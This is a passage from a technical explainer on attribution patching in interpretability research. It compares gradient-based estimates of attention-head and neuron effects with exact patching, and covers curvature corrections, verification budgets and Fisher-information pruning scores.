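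### Weak agreement with measured effects, good circuits

The estimates looked much worse in an early comparison. In 2023, Syed and colleagues scored the connections of a small four-layer model on completing Python docstrings, the text that documents a function. They plotted the scores against the exact patching effects, and a fitted straight line explained only 27% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with a slope of 0.53.

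Syed and colleagues inferred from the slope that the scores were about twice as large as the true effects. But scatter alone can also produce a low slope, because the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 implies that the scores and the exact effects had almost the same spread. Fitting the line the other way, to predict scores from effects, would give a slope of $0.27/0.53 = 0.51$, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the scores were about half as large as the true effects.

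Some scores were clearly too large. For these outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its contrasting one. The metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

The same kind of score was nevertheless good at recovering known circuits. On the John and Mary task, only six connections outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Inaccurate scores can still recover a circuit because its connections only need to score higher than the rest. Suppose two connections in a circuit have true effects of 1 and 3 but scores of 3 and 1, while hundreds of others have effects and scores near zero. The scores rank the two connections in the wrong order and miss each effect by 2, but a cutoff of 0.5 still recovers the circuit perfectly.

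The reference circuits also came from earlier researchers' analysis, not from a list of exact effects. Recovering those circuits well therefore does not show that the scores match the effect of patching each connection.

### The reliability score

To identify untrustworthy estimates without patching, Zhang and Wang use the split of the error from the first section, into a quadratic term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ and a remainder $\Phi(\delta)$. If the curvature changes along the step at a rate of at most $L_3$, the remainder satisfies

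$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac16 L_3\,|\delta|^3.$$

The quadratic term is usually the larger part of the error when the step is small. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and call the result the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top}H\delta\right|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. A score near 0 means the curvature at the start barely matters. At a score of 1, the quadratic term is as large as the estimate and can double or cancel it.

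Suppose the metric changes along the step as $M(t) = t - 0.4t^2 + 0.1t^3$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 1, so the first-order estimate is 1. The true change is $1 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7$. The second derivative at the start is $-0.8$, which gives a quadratic term of $-0.4$ and a reliability score of 0.4. The actual error is 0.3, or 30% of the estimate.

The score overstates the error here because it leaves out the remainder of 0.1. With $\alpha = L_3|\delta|^3/(3\,|\delta^{\top}H\delta|)$, Zhang and Wang prove that, whenever $\alpha < 1$,

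$$(1-\alpha)\tilde R \;\le\; \frac{|\Delta-\hat\Delta|}{|\hat\Delta|} \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\tilde R.$$

In the example, the third derivative is 0.6, so $\alpha = 0.6/(3\times0.8) = 0.25$. The relative error must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and it is exactly 0.3.

For a real model, $L_3$ is unknown, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at three points along each step and checked whether the remainder stayed within the resulting limit. It did for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the violations in GPT-2 small were in the first layer.

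They also tested how well the score identifies bad estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to check exactly than for proving an estimate wrong.

A saturated softmax gets a high reliability score even though its curvature is tiny in absolute terms. The earlier two-token softmax, whose score gap falls from 8 to −2, has a reliability score of 5. This correctly marks the first-order estimate as useless, although adding the quadratic term barely improves it.

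### Computing the correction

The Hessian $H$ is far too large to write out. In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 numbers at each position before the output matrix, or 6,400 for a text of 100 tokens, so its Hessian has about 41 million entries. The correction needs only the curvature along the direction of the step, which a Hessian-vector product provides:

1. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient $g = \nabla M(z)$, keeping the record of operations so that the software can differentiate $g$ itself.
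2. Take the dot product $g\cdot\delta$, with $\delta$ held constant.
3. Run backward from this single number. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $\delta$ with $H\delta$, halve it, and add the result to the first-order estimate.

The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

For zero ablation, the correction is half the second derivative of the metric with respect to the head's gate. In the two-token example from the section on gate gradients, the correction is 0.031 for both tokens. Adding it raises the estimated change in loss from 0.25 to 0.281 for "sat" and from −0.25 to −0.219 for "ran". Both corrected estimates match the true effects to three decimal places.

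In the cubic example, the corrected estimate is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. This is closer to the true change of 0.7 than the first-order estimate of 1, but too low. In general, the correction removes only the quadratic part of the error.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the heads whose reliability score is above a threshold. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the gain from correcting every head, with a stated 28% of the computation. But computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so skipping the correction for heads below the threshold saves almost no computation. The score can save computation only if the flagged heads then get a slower method, such as a correction in several steps or an exact patch.

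### Taking several smaller steps

When the remainder is large, one correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the path into $K$ equal parts and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(z_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(z_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad z_k = z + \frac{k}{K}\delta.$$

In the cubic example with two steps, the first half starts with a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −0.8, so it contributes $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. At the midpoint the slope is 0.675 and the second derivative is −0.5, so the second half contributes $0.3375 - 0.0625 = 0.275$. The total is 0.675, which is 0.025 below the true change.

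Doubling the number of steps has divided the error by four, from 0.1 to 0.025. Each part is $1/K$ as long, so its remainder is at most $1/K^3$ of the original limit. Adding up $K$ of them gives

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta_K| \le \frac{L_3\,|\delta|^3}{6K^2}.$$

With five steps, the estimate for the cubic would be 0.696.

Taking several steps can also improve a saturated estimate, because later steps start where the function is steeper. For the two-token softmax, five steps give an estimated change in attention weight of −0.95, which is 8% too large in magnitude, whereas the one-step correction captured only 2% of the change.

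### Results for the five largest heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on three tasks, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The first task was the John and Mary sentence with the names swapped. The second was to continue "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year, and the third was to complete factual statements. In the last two, the contrasting prompt had a random token in the third position. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

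For each model, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects. They divided this average by the difference between the largest and smallest true effects, so an error of 50% means the estimates were off by half of that difference on average. The last column shows Edin and colleagues' method, GIM.

| Task and model | First-order | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
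|---|---|---|---|---|
| **John and Mary** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| **Later years** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 39.7% |
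| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| **Factual statements** | | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

The table omits one result, a fall from 7.41% to 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on the later-years task. Zhang and Wang note that the task requires each two-digit number to be a single token and that Gemma splits these numbers into two tokens, so it is unclear what this result measured.

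Across the 13 remaining pairs of model and task, one step reduces the error by a median of 23%, and five steps reduce it by a median of 40%. The correction works best on the John and Mary task, where five steps remove more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On factual statements, no model's error falls by more than a quarter.

Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduces the top-five error for heads by 72–90%, which does not match these results. That range instead matches the median reduction in relative error over all heads, measured separately on four models. For a typical head in Pythia-410M, the error falls from 4.1% to 1.1%, or by 72%. A typical head has a small effect, so this reduction is weak evidence about the heads that matter most. On factual statements, the same model's top five heads still have an error of 65.6% after one step.

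### One step that overshoots, and errors that remain

In Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, one correction step more than doubles the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to head outputs changing too much for a quadratic approximation. Five steps reduce the error to 18.0%, which supports their explanation. But if all of the 47.5% had come from the remainder and fallen as $1/K^2$, five steps would have left about 2%.

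Per-head integrated gradients also stop well short of zero. With enough steps they should reach the exact effect of patching one head, yet in this case the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On factual statements, they stopped close to the five-step correction in all three models where Zhang and Wang ran both:

| Model, factual statements | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
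|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.7% | 40.6% |

Two methods that should both converge to the exact patching values converge to the same wrong values, which suggests that much of the remaining error does not come from curvature. The estimates may be based on a different change from the one the exact patch makes. If so, this mismatch also causes part of the first-order error on these tasks, and the gradient estimates may be more accurate than the table suggests.

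### A head that the gradient ranks too low

On the John and Mary task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Its first-order estimate is 0.174, less than a quarter of the true effect, which ranks it 27th. A researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by first-order estimate would miss it.

One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 is far above the threshold of 0.3, so it flags the head. The score still understates the error, which is actually 3.4 times the first-order estimate.

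With the correction, the estimated top 10 contains nine of the true top 10 heads instead of eight, and the estimated top 20 contains all 20 of the true top heads instead of 19. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changes. Its Kendall correlation with the true ranking, which measures how often pairs of heads are in the right order, goes from 0.568 to 0.567. Correcting a few large errors therefore helps more with identifying the most important heads than with ordering the weak heads that pruning removes.

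On the later-years task in the same model, the five-step correction increased the share of the true top five heads that were found, from an average of 70% to 83%.

### Local or downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinear function. This seems compatible with the finding of Kramár and colleagues that saturated softmaxes cause many false negatives, because they found the problem mainly in queries and keys. Zhang and Wang scored head outputs, where the error can come only from later functions, including the softmaxes of later heads.

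So both accounts can be right for heads. Recomputing the softmax removes the most obvious source of error for a query or key. The curvature correction for a head's output covers all the later functions together, but it doesn't show which of them causes the error.

For neurons, the evidence against local curvature is weaker. Let $z$ be a neuron's input and $a = f(z)$ its output after the activation function. The chain rule gives

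$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term is the effect of local curvature, and the second is the effect of downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang compared the full curvature on the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, the two were almost uncorrelated, and using $f''(z)$ as a correction gave errors above 750%. However, the local term is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $dM/da$, so the mismatch could come entirely from differences in how strongly each neuron affects the output.

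Their other measurements suggest that local curvature strongly affects the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2% for neurons patched before their activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so the activation function must account for most of the difference.

A test on the last layer of the same model supports the same conclusion. After a neuron's activation function in that layer, only the final rescaling and the conversion to logits remain. The first-order error was still 33% when the metric was the raw logit of the correct word, and 41% when it was the log-probability, so the final softmax added comparatively little.

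### Why GIM does worse on single heads

GIM had a larger top-five error than the uncorrected gradient in 12 of the 13 pairs of model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B on factual statements, it identified 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46% for the uncorrected gradient. Yet it improved the estimate for a typical head. On Pythia-410M, the median error over heads was 4.4% with ordinary gradients, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with the one-step curvature correction.

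The main reason is probably that Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the joint effect of changing several attention scores. Later heads can compensate for a patch to a single head, and this compensation is part of the patch's true effect, but GIM removes it from the estimate.

GIM's repeated halving of gradients may also distort the largest effects, because it shrinks the scores of heads that act through later attention but not those of heads that act directly on the output. This would change the ranking of important heads but barely affect the error in the score of a head that does almost nothing.

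Better estimates of single effects do not necessarily produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang ran the five-step correction on connections in six combinations of model and task from the *MIB* benchmark, and its performance ratio was higher than that of plain gradients in all six. In Edin and colleagues' tests, GIM's ratio was higher still in five of the six and about the same in the other. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, for example, the ratios were 0.86 for plain gradients, 1.33 for the five-step correction and 2.47 for GIM. The benchmark patches many connections at once, which is closer to the effect GIM estimates.

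### What it costs to isolate one head's curvature

A Hessian-vector product for a single head takes an extra backward pass, which uses about as much computation as two forward passes. An exact patch of that head takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Correcting heads one at a time therefore makes little sense unless the patch is hard to run.

Integrated gradients can also require more passes than exact patching. Zhang and Wang considered them infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because ten steps for each of the model's 1,024 heads take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which comes to about 25 days on one graphics card for a whole task. Exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

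Curvature is cheap only if one Hessian-vector product serves all the heads. Zhang and Wang describe such a batched version as the reason their method works on large models. It stacks the changes in all head outputs into one vector, computes a single product, and reads off each head's part. For head $h$, this gives

$$\tfrac12\sum_k \delta_h^{\top}H_{hk}\,\delta_k,$$

where $H_{hk}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the outputs of heads $h$ and $k$. Only the term with $k=h$ belongs in the correction for removing head $h$ alone. The others are interactions with the rest of the heads.

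These interactions can make a correct estimate wrong. In the earlier example of a layer that needs both of its heads, the metric is $g_1g_2$ and each gate gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing one head. The metric has no curvature along either gate alone, but the batched product adds 0.5 to each estimate, changing it from −1 to −0.5. Like a path average, the corrected estimate gives each head a share of the effect of removing both.

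The interactions between heads are large in real models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured them in Qwen3-8B on the John and Mary task. For each head, they divided the square root of the sum of its squared interactions by the head's own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77 for all 1,152.

Multiplying each head's change by +1 or −1 at random can separate its own curvature from its interactions with other heads, because the interaction terms average to zero over many repetitions. But if the noise from those terms in one repetition is 77 times as large as the curvature, reducing it to the size of the curvature would take about $77^2$, or roughly 6,000, Hessian-vector products. Patching every head exactly would take 1,152 forward passes.

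Direct timings also favour exact patching. Zhang and colleagues, whose method learns corrections from a few exact patches, compared the approaches on feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Each selective method treated about 256 neurons per layer. The table gives results for the John and Mary task, with the error as a share of the summed true effects over all 14,336 neurons in a layer.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
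|---|---|---|
| First-order only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of a small fraction of the neurons took longer than patching every neuron in the layer, partly because of the implementation. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, but the patches ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time.

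## Checking the scores with a limited number of exact ablations

Exact patches run quickly in batches, so a researcher can use first-order scores only to choose the heads that look most important, then measure their effects directly. The researcher could still overlook a head that matters but has a low score.

### Score, check, then test the rest

The working routine has three steps:

1. Compute a first-order score for every head on every prompt and average the absolute values.
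2. Patch or ablate the highest-scoring heads exactly, one at a time, with the same metric and replacement value as the score. Replace their estimates with the measured effects.
3. Patch random groups of the remaining heads to test whether any of them has a large effect.

Kramár and colleagues call the second step verification. Heads that the reliability score flags can go on the list too.

Verifying the top-ranked heads exposes each false positive with one forward pass per prompt, but it misses any false negatives further down the ranking. The researcher could extend the list until the measured effects become tiny, but a head with a saturated path to the output might still be hundreds of places lower. Spot checks are unlikely to find it. If 974 heads remain and the researcher patches 50 at random, the chance of including that head is about 5%.

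### A budget for 1,024 heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. For 100 prompt pairs, the costs in forward passes are roughly as follows:

| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| First-order scores for all heads | 400 |
| Exact patches of the top 50 heads | 5,000 |
| Random groups of the other 974 heads | 1,000–4,000 |
| Exact patches of all heads | 102,400 |

The first three steps together take less than a tenth of the passes needed to patch every head.

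Whether 50 heads is enough depends on the task. In GPT-2 small, the 20 highest-scoring heads include 19 of the true top 20 on the John and Mary task. On the later-years task, Zhang and Wang found that the 20 highest-scoring heads include an average of only 49% of the true top 20. Some of those misses may be harmless, because heads around twentieth place can have nearly equal effects, but a list of 20 would still be too short to rely on.

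Another way to use about 5,000 passes is to patch all 1,024 heads on five prompts. This would expose any false negative that recurs on most prompts, but averages over five prompts are noisy.

### When to ablate every head

For many models, patching every head is the better choice, because patching only the top-scoring heads saves little time and could miss an important one. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact head patches on Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds, using short prompts in batches of 16. At that rate, all 102,400 patches in the budget above would take about 15 minutes, and patching only the top 50 heads would take 44 seconds.

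Some experiments need many more patches and so take much longer. Scoring each head separately at 20 token positions would increase the time from 15 minutes to five hours. Removing half of the 1,024 heads one at a time, and measuring all the remaining heads again before each removal, would take about four days. Longer texts and larger models also make each pass slower. Timing a few hundred patches and scaling up is a good way to estimate the total time before choosing a method.

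Kramár and colleagues designed their method for much larger searches. They find 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, counting each feed-forward neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt. They consider the method unnecessary for patching whole layers on short prompts.

### The cost of verified recall

In their Pythia tests, Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the forward passes needed to find the true top $K$ components, which they call the cost of verified recall. If $E$ is the cost of computing the scores and $r_h$ is the position of head $h$ in the ranking by score, this cost is

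$$C(K) = E + \max_{h\,\in\,\text{true top }K} r_h.$$

The maximum appears because the researcher works down the list and has to reach the lowest-ranked of the $K$ heads.

A single false negative can greatly increase the number of patches needed. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 ranks seventh by true effect on the John and Mary task but 27th by score, so finding the true top seven by patching heads in order of score takes at least 27 patches per prompt. Those 27 patches are also enough to find the true top 20, because L4H11 is the only one of those heads outside the top 20 by score. Finding nine of the true top ten takes at most 15 patches.

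On Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several ways of searching without gradients:

- patching components in random order
- patching random subsets and estimating each component's effect from the results
- patching fixed blocks of components, then examining the members of the blocks with the largest effects
- dividing blocks into smaller blocks in several stages

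All of these take much more compute than attribution patching. After the corrections for saturation and cancellation, few false negatives remained. Requiring only 90% of the top $K$ components removed most of the penalty for the last hard-to-find ones.

They also summarised the compute each method needs in one number, weighting the compute for the top $K$ by $1/K$ so that large values of $K$ would not dominate. GradDrop, the correction for cancelling paths, looks worse on this summary than on the full curves. Its extra backward passes come before the first patch, so they add proportionally more compute when $K$ is small.

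Calculating how many patches are needed to reach a given verified recall requires the true effects of all components. The calculation can help researchers choose a method, but it cannot help them decide when to stop patching a new model.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

For that purpose, Kramár and colleagues developed a diagnostic that patches many unchecked components at once:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores.
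2. Draw a prompt pair at random. Select each remaining component with a small probability $p$, patch all the selected ones together, and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this $m$ times.
4. For each component $h$, take the average change over the passes that included it and subtract the average over the passes that left it out. Call the difference $d_h$ and its standard error $s_h$.
5. Calculate the upper confidence bound

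$$B = \max_h\left(|d_h| + t\,s_h\right),$$

where $t$ is the critical value of a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances.

If the test's assumptions hold and $t$ is chosen for 95% confidence, the largest missed effect is below $B$ in at least 95% of repetitions. The critical value does not need to be stricter for more components, because $B$ is too low only if the bound for the component with the largest missed effect is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

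Suppose 974 heads remain, $p$ is 0.03 and $m$ is 1,000. Each pass patches about 29 heads, and each head is patched in about 30 passes. If the measured changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, mostly because the prompts differ, the standard error of $d_h$ is about 0.0185. Even if every head's average effect were zero, the largest of the 974 differences would typically be about 0.06, and the bound would be about 0.09. With 4,000 passes, the bound would fall to just under 0.05. The researcher could then rule out a missed head with an effect of 0.1, but not one with an effect of 0.03.

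In this example, the diagnostic saves computation only because there are many prompts. With one prompt pair, 974 exact patches would make the diagnostic unnecessary. With 100 pairs, exact patching would take 97,400 passes, while the diagnostic draws a new pair for each pass and still needs only a few thousand.

The comparison between passes relies on additivity. If patching a group has the same effect as the sum of patching each member alone, the other members contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. Kramár and colleagues also worked out what happens when pairs of components interact. Let $\sigma_{hk}$ be the extra effect of patching $h$ and $k$ together. The average value of the difference is then

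$$\mathbb{E}[d_h] = \Delta_h + p\sum_{k\neq h}\sigma_{hk}.$$

For example, suppose a head's true effect is 0.5 and its interactions with the other heads add up to −20. The average difference is 0.3 when $p = 0.01$ and −0.1 when $p = 0.03$. In the second case, the test could put the bound well below the head's true effect. More passes would reduce the random error but not this bias.

A smaller $p$ reduces the bias but includes each head in fewer passes. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently gave worse estimates of the effects. The t-test assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed. This was usually true in their data, but they suggest that bootstrap resampling may be more reliable.

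They tested the diagnostic after setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest corrected scores. One case had a large false negative, and the bound reached that component's true effect fairly early. Another case, averaged over a set of prompt pairs, had no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they added passes.

With many prompts, the bound applies to the size of a head's average effect, so the diagnostic cannot detect a head whose effects cancel between prompts. It can also miss a head that has an effect of 2 on one prompt in 100 and none on the others, because the average effect is only 0.02. Finding such heads requires looking at individual prompts.

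### Correcting the scores that nobody checked

An exact patch also reveals the error of the first-order estimate it replaces. Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses these errors to correct other estimates. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Divide the components into eight equal groups by the size of their scores. Patch a few from each group exactly.
2. Subtract each estimate from the measured effect, and take the median of these errors.
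3. Add the median to the estimate of every unmeasured component.
4. Spend the remaining patches on the components with the highest scores.

Suppose the estimates for five unmeasured heads have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, whose absolute values add up to 0.09. If the sample gives the correct median of 0.02, the correction reduces this total to 0.05. It improves three estimates, leaves the first as far off as before, and makes the last one worse. The method works when most errors have the same sign and similar sizes. It uses the median because a few very large errors would distort a mean.

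Patches used for the sample can't be used on the highest-scoring components, so the shared correction has to reduce the error more than those patches would have. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. They used 256 exact patches per layer, including 64 for the sample. They compared this method, Guided-AP, with using the same running time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower on the John and Mary task, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

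The time savings varied more. On the John and Mary task, Guided-AP got the total error below 1% of the total true effect in 2.1 seconds per layer, while patching the highest-scoring neurons alone took 16.4 seconds to reach 1%. For subject–verb agreement, however, 32 ordinary patches reached 1% in 0.4 seconds, faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP's error stopped at 1.2%.

These gains do little for finding important components, because both methods already identified nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate also cannot change their signed order, so it cannot move an underestimated neuron past its neighbours. It can change their order by absolute value. For example, a correction of 0.01 turns estimates of 0.01 and −0.02 into 0.02 and −0.01.

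### Correcting average head effects

Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each head from earlier prompts. This works if a head's error is similar from prompt to prompt. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues split the calibration prompts in half and compared the errors of heads measured in both halves. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.81.

The experiment used 1,600 exact measurements for each combination of model and task, spread over 50 calibration prompts. For each measured head, the average error in its first-order estimates was added to its average first-order estimate on 100 new prompts. Heads without measurements kept their original estimates.

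On factual completion, correcting the first-order scores with the calibration measurements reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. Only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, were corrected, so a small share of the heads must have caused most of the error. Across all the tasks, using the calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the first-order scores.

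On the John and Mary task, the same procedure raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. It brought no clear improvement on subject–verb agreement in either model.

Even where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for calibration is worthwhile only above about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same computation to patch the highest-scoring heads exactly was better in every case they tested.

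### Why the highest-scoring heads are a poor sample

Patching a representative sample is worthwhile even though verification already provides exact measurements of the highest-scoring components, because their errors are often very different from those of the rest. In the example with five small errors, a correction of 0.2 learned from high-scoring components would raise the total error from 0.09 to 0.93.

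Zhang and colleagues tried this shortcut on Gemma-2-9B with the same 256 patches per layer. The table gives the error relative to using all the patches for verification and correcting nothing.

| Task | No correction | Median error of highest-scoring neurons | Median error of representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
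| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The shortcut increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. A simple random sample worked about as well as a sample stratified by score, so the sample mainly needs to include ordinary components.

There is also a selection effect, because a component is more likely to rank near the top if the first-order estimate exaggerates its effect. The highest-scoring components therefore include too many overestimates and leave out heads like L4H11, whose effects the estimate understates.

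The same problem can affect a single head across prompts. To calculate the average corrections, Zhang and colleagues measured the roughly 32 highest-scoring heads on each calibration prompt, so many heads were measured only on prompts where their scores were unusually high. Suppose a head's error is 1 on the 20% of prompts where it scores highest and −0.1 on the others. Its average error is 0.12, but measuring it only on the high-scoring prompts gives 1. Adding 1 to the average estimate leaves an error of 0.88, about seven times the original.

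A correction reduces the error of an average only if it has the same sign as the error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure on Qwen2.5-7B consistent with this kind of selection, although they did not rerun the calibration with randomly chosen measurements to confirm this. For heads, a full calibration would avoid the problem. At the speed they measured, patching all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on 50 prompts would take about eight minutes.

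## Fisher information of head gates as a pruning score

Some pruning methods average the square of the gate gradient instead of its absolute value. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives this score as an estimate of how much removing a set of heads raises the average loss. It uses the same derivatives as the absolute score, so it takes no extra backward passes.

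### From the average loss to the squared gradient

Write $a_h(x)$ for the gate gradient of head $h$ on text $x$, and let $S$ be the set of heads to remove. The derivation has four steps:

1. Expand the average loss to second order in the gates. If $\bar a_h$ is the mean gate gradient and $H_{hk}$ is the mean second derivative with respect to the gates of heads $h$ and $k$, removing $S$ changes the average loss by about

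$$-\sum_{h\in S}\bar a_h+\tfrac12\sum_{h,k\in S}H_{hk}.$$

2. Drop the first sum, assuming that training has reached a minimum, where the mean gradients are zero. *Optimal Brain Damage* made the same assumption for single weights.
3. Replace each $H_{hk}$ with the average product of the two gate gradients, $F_{hk}=\frac1N\sum_n a_h(x_n)\,a_k(x_n)$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the gates.
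4. Ignore the products between different heads, which leaves $\tfrac12\sum_{h\in S}F_{hh}$.

The factor of one half doesn't affect the ranking, so the score of head $h$ is $F_{hh}$, its mean squared gate gradient. In the two-token example, the gate gradient is −0.25 for "sat" and +0.25 for "ran". Its mean square is 0.0625, and half of that is 0.031, which matches the true rise in average loss.

As with absolute values, gradients have to be squared before they are averaged. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that squaring a batch's mean gradient adds products of different examples' gradients. *F-WANDA* (2026), which uses squared gradients to prune weights in large language models, compared the two orders on LLaMA-2-7B. The pruned model scored about 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when the gradients were squared first. When they were averaged first, it scored 41.6%,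 almost the same as the 41.5% from a method that uses no gradients.

### Squares compared with absolute values

Squaring gives more weight to heads that matter a great deal on a few texts:

| Gate gradient | Mean absolute value | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 on every text | 1 | 1 |
| ±4 on one text in eight, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Pruning by mean absolute gradient removes the second head before the first, and pruning by mean square reverses that order. The mean square equals the square of the mean absolute value plus the variance of the absolute values between texts, so if two heads have the same mean absolute gradient, the one whose absolute gradients vary more gets the higher mean square. The two rankings would be identical if every head's gradients followed a normal distribution with mean zero. They are also identical when the score covers only one prediction, as in *Reallocating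 Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), which takes the absolute gate gradient at a single step of text generation.

Sheth and colleagues found that masking a head in a real model sometimes causes a large spike in loss on a few examples. They take the median over examples so that these spikes don't determine the ranking, which makes it more stable. A median would give the second head in the table a score of zero. Squaring instead protects such a head from pruning, which helps if the rare texts matter and hurts if the large gradients are errors of the linear estimate.

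Squared scores also need more texts. In about 8% of samples of 32 texts, the second head in the table has at most one large gradient, and its mean square falls below that of the first head. However, *PIP* (2025) found that combining gradients by their squares worked better for pruning a large language model than using their absolute values or their maximum.

### Choosing what to remove under a compute limit

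Kwon and colleagues prune BERT's feed-forward layers along with its heads. Each of the 12 layers has 3,072 feed-forward units, called filters, and every filter gets a gate too. The model therefore has about 37,000 gates, compared with 110 million weights, few enough to score with 2,000 training examples.

A head has 128 times as many weights as a filter, so removing it saves much more computation. Given a limit on the total, the search works as follows:

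1. For each possible number of remaining heads, from 0 to 144, keep the heads with the highest scores.
2. Spend the rest of the compute budget on the highest-scoring filters.
3. Add up the scores of everything removed, and choose the option with the smallest total.

For example, if the least important head scores 2 and the 128 least important filters score 1.5 together, removing the filters is better. Because each head needs the same amount of computation as any other head, and each filter the same as any other filter, the search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible sum of scores, though not necessarily the smallest loss. A variant of the search limits running time on a particular chip instead of computation.

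Because the scores are not normalised within layers, the search can remove many heads from one layer and few from another. Removing an equal share of every layer instead, with the same Fisher scores, lowered accuracy by up to 8.6 points.

### Rearranging the removed heads

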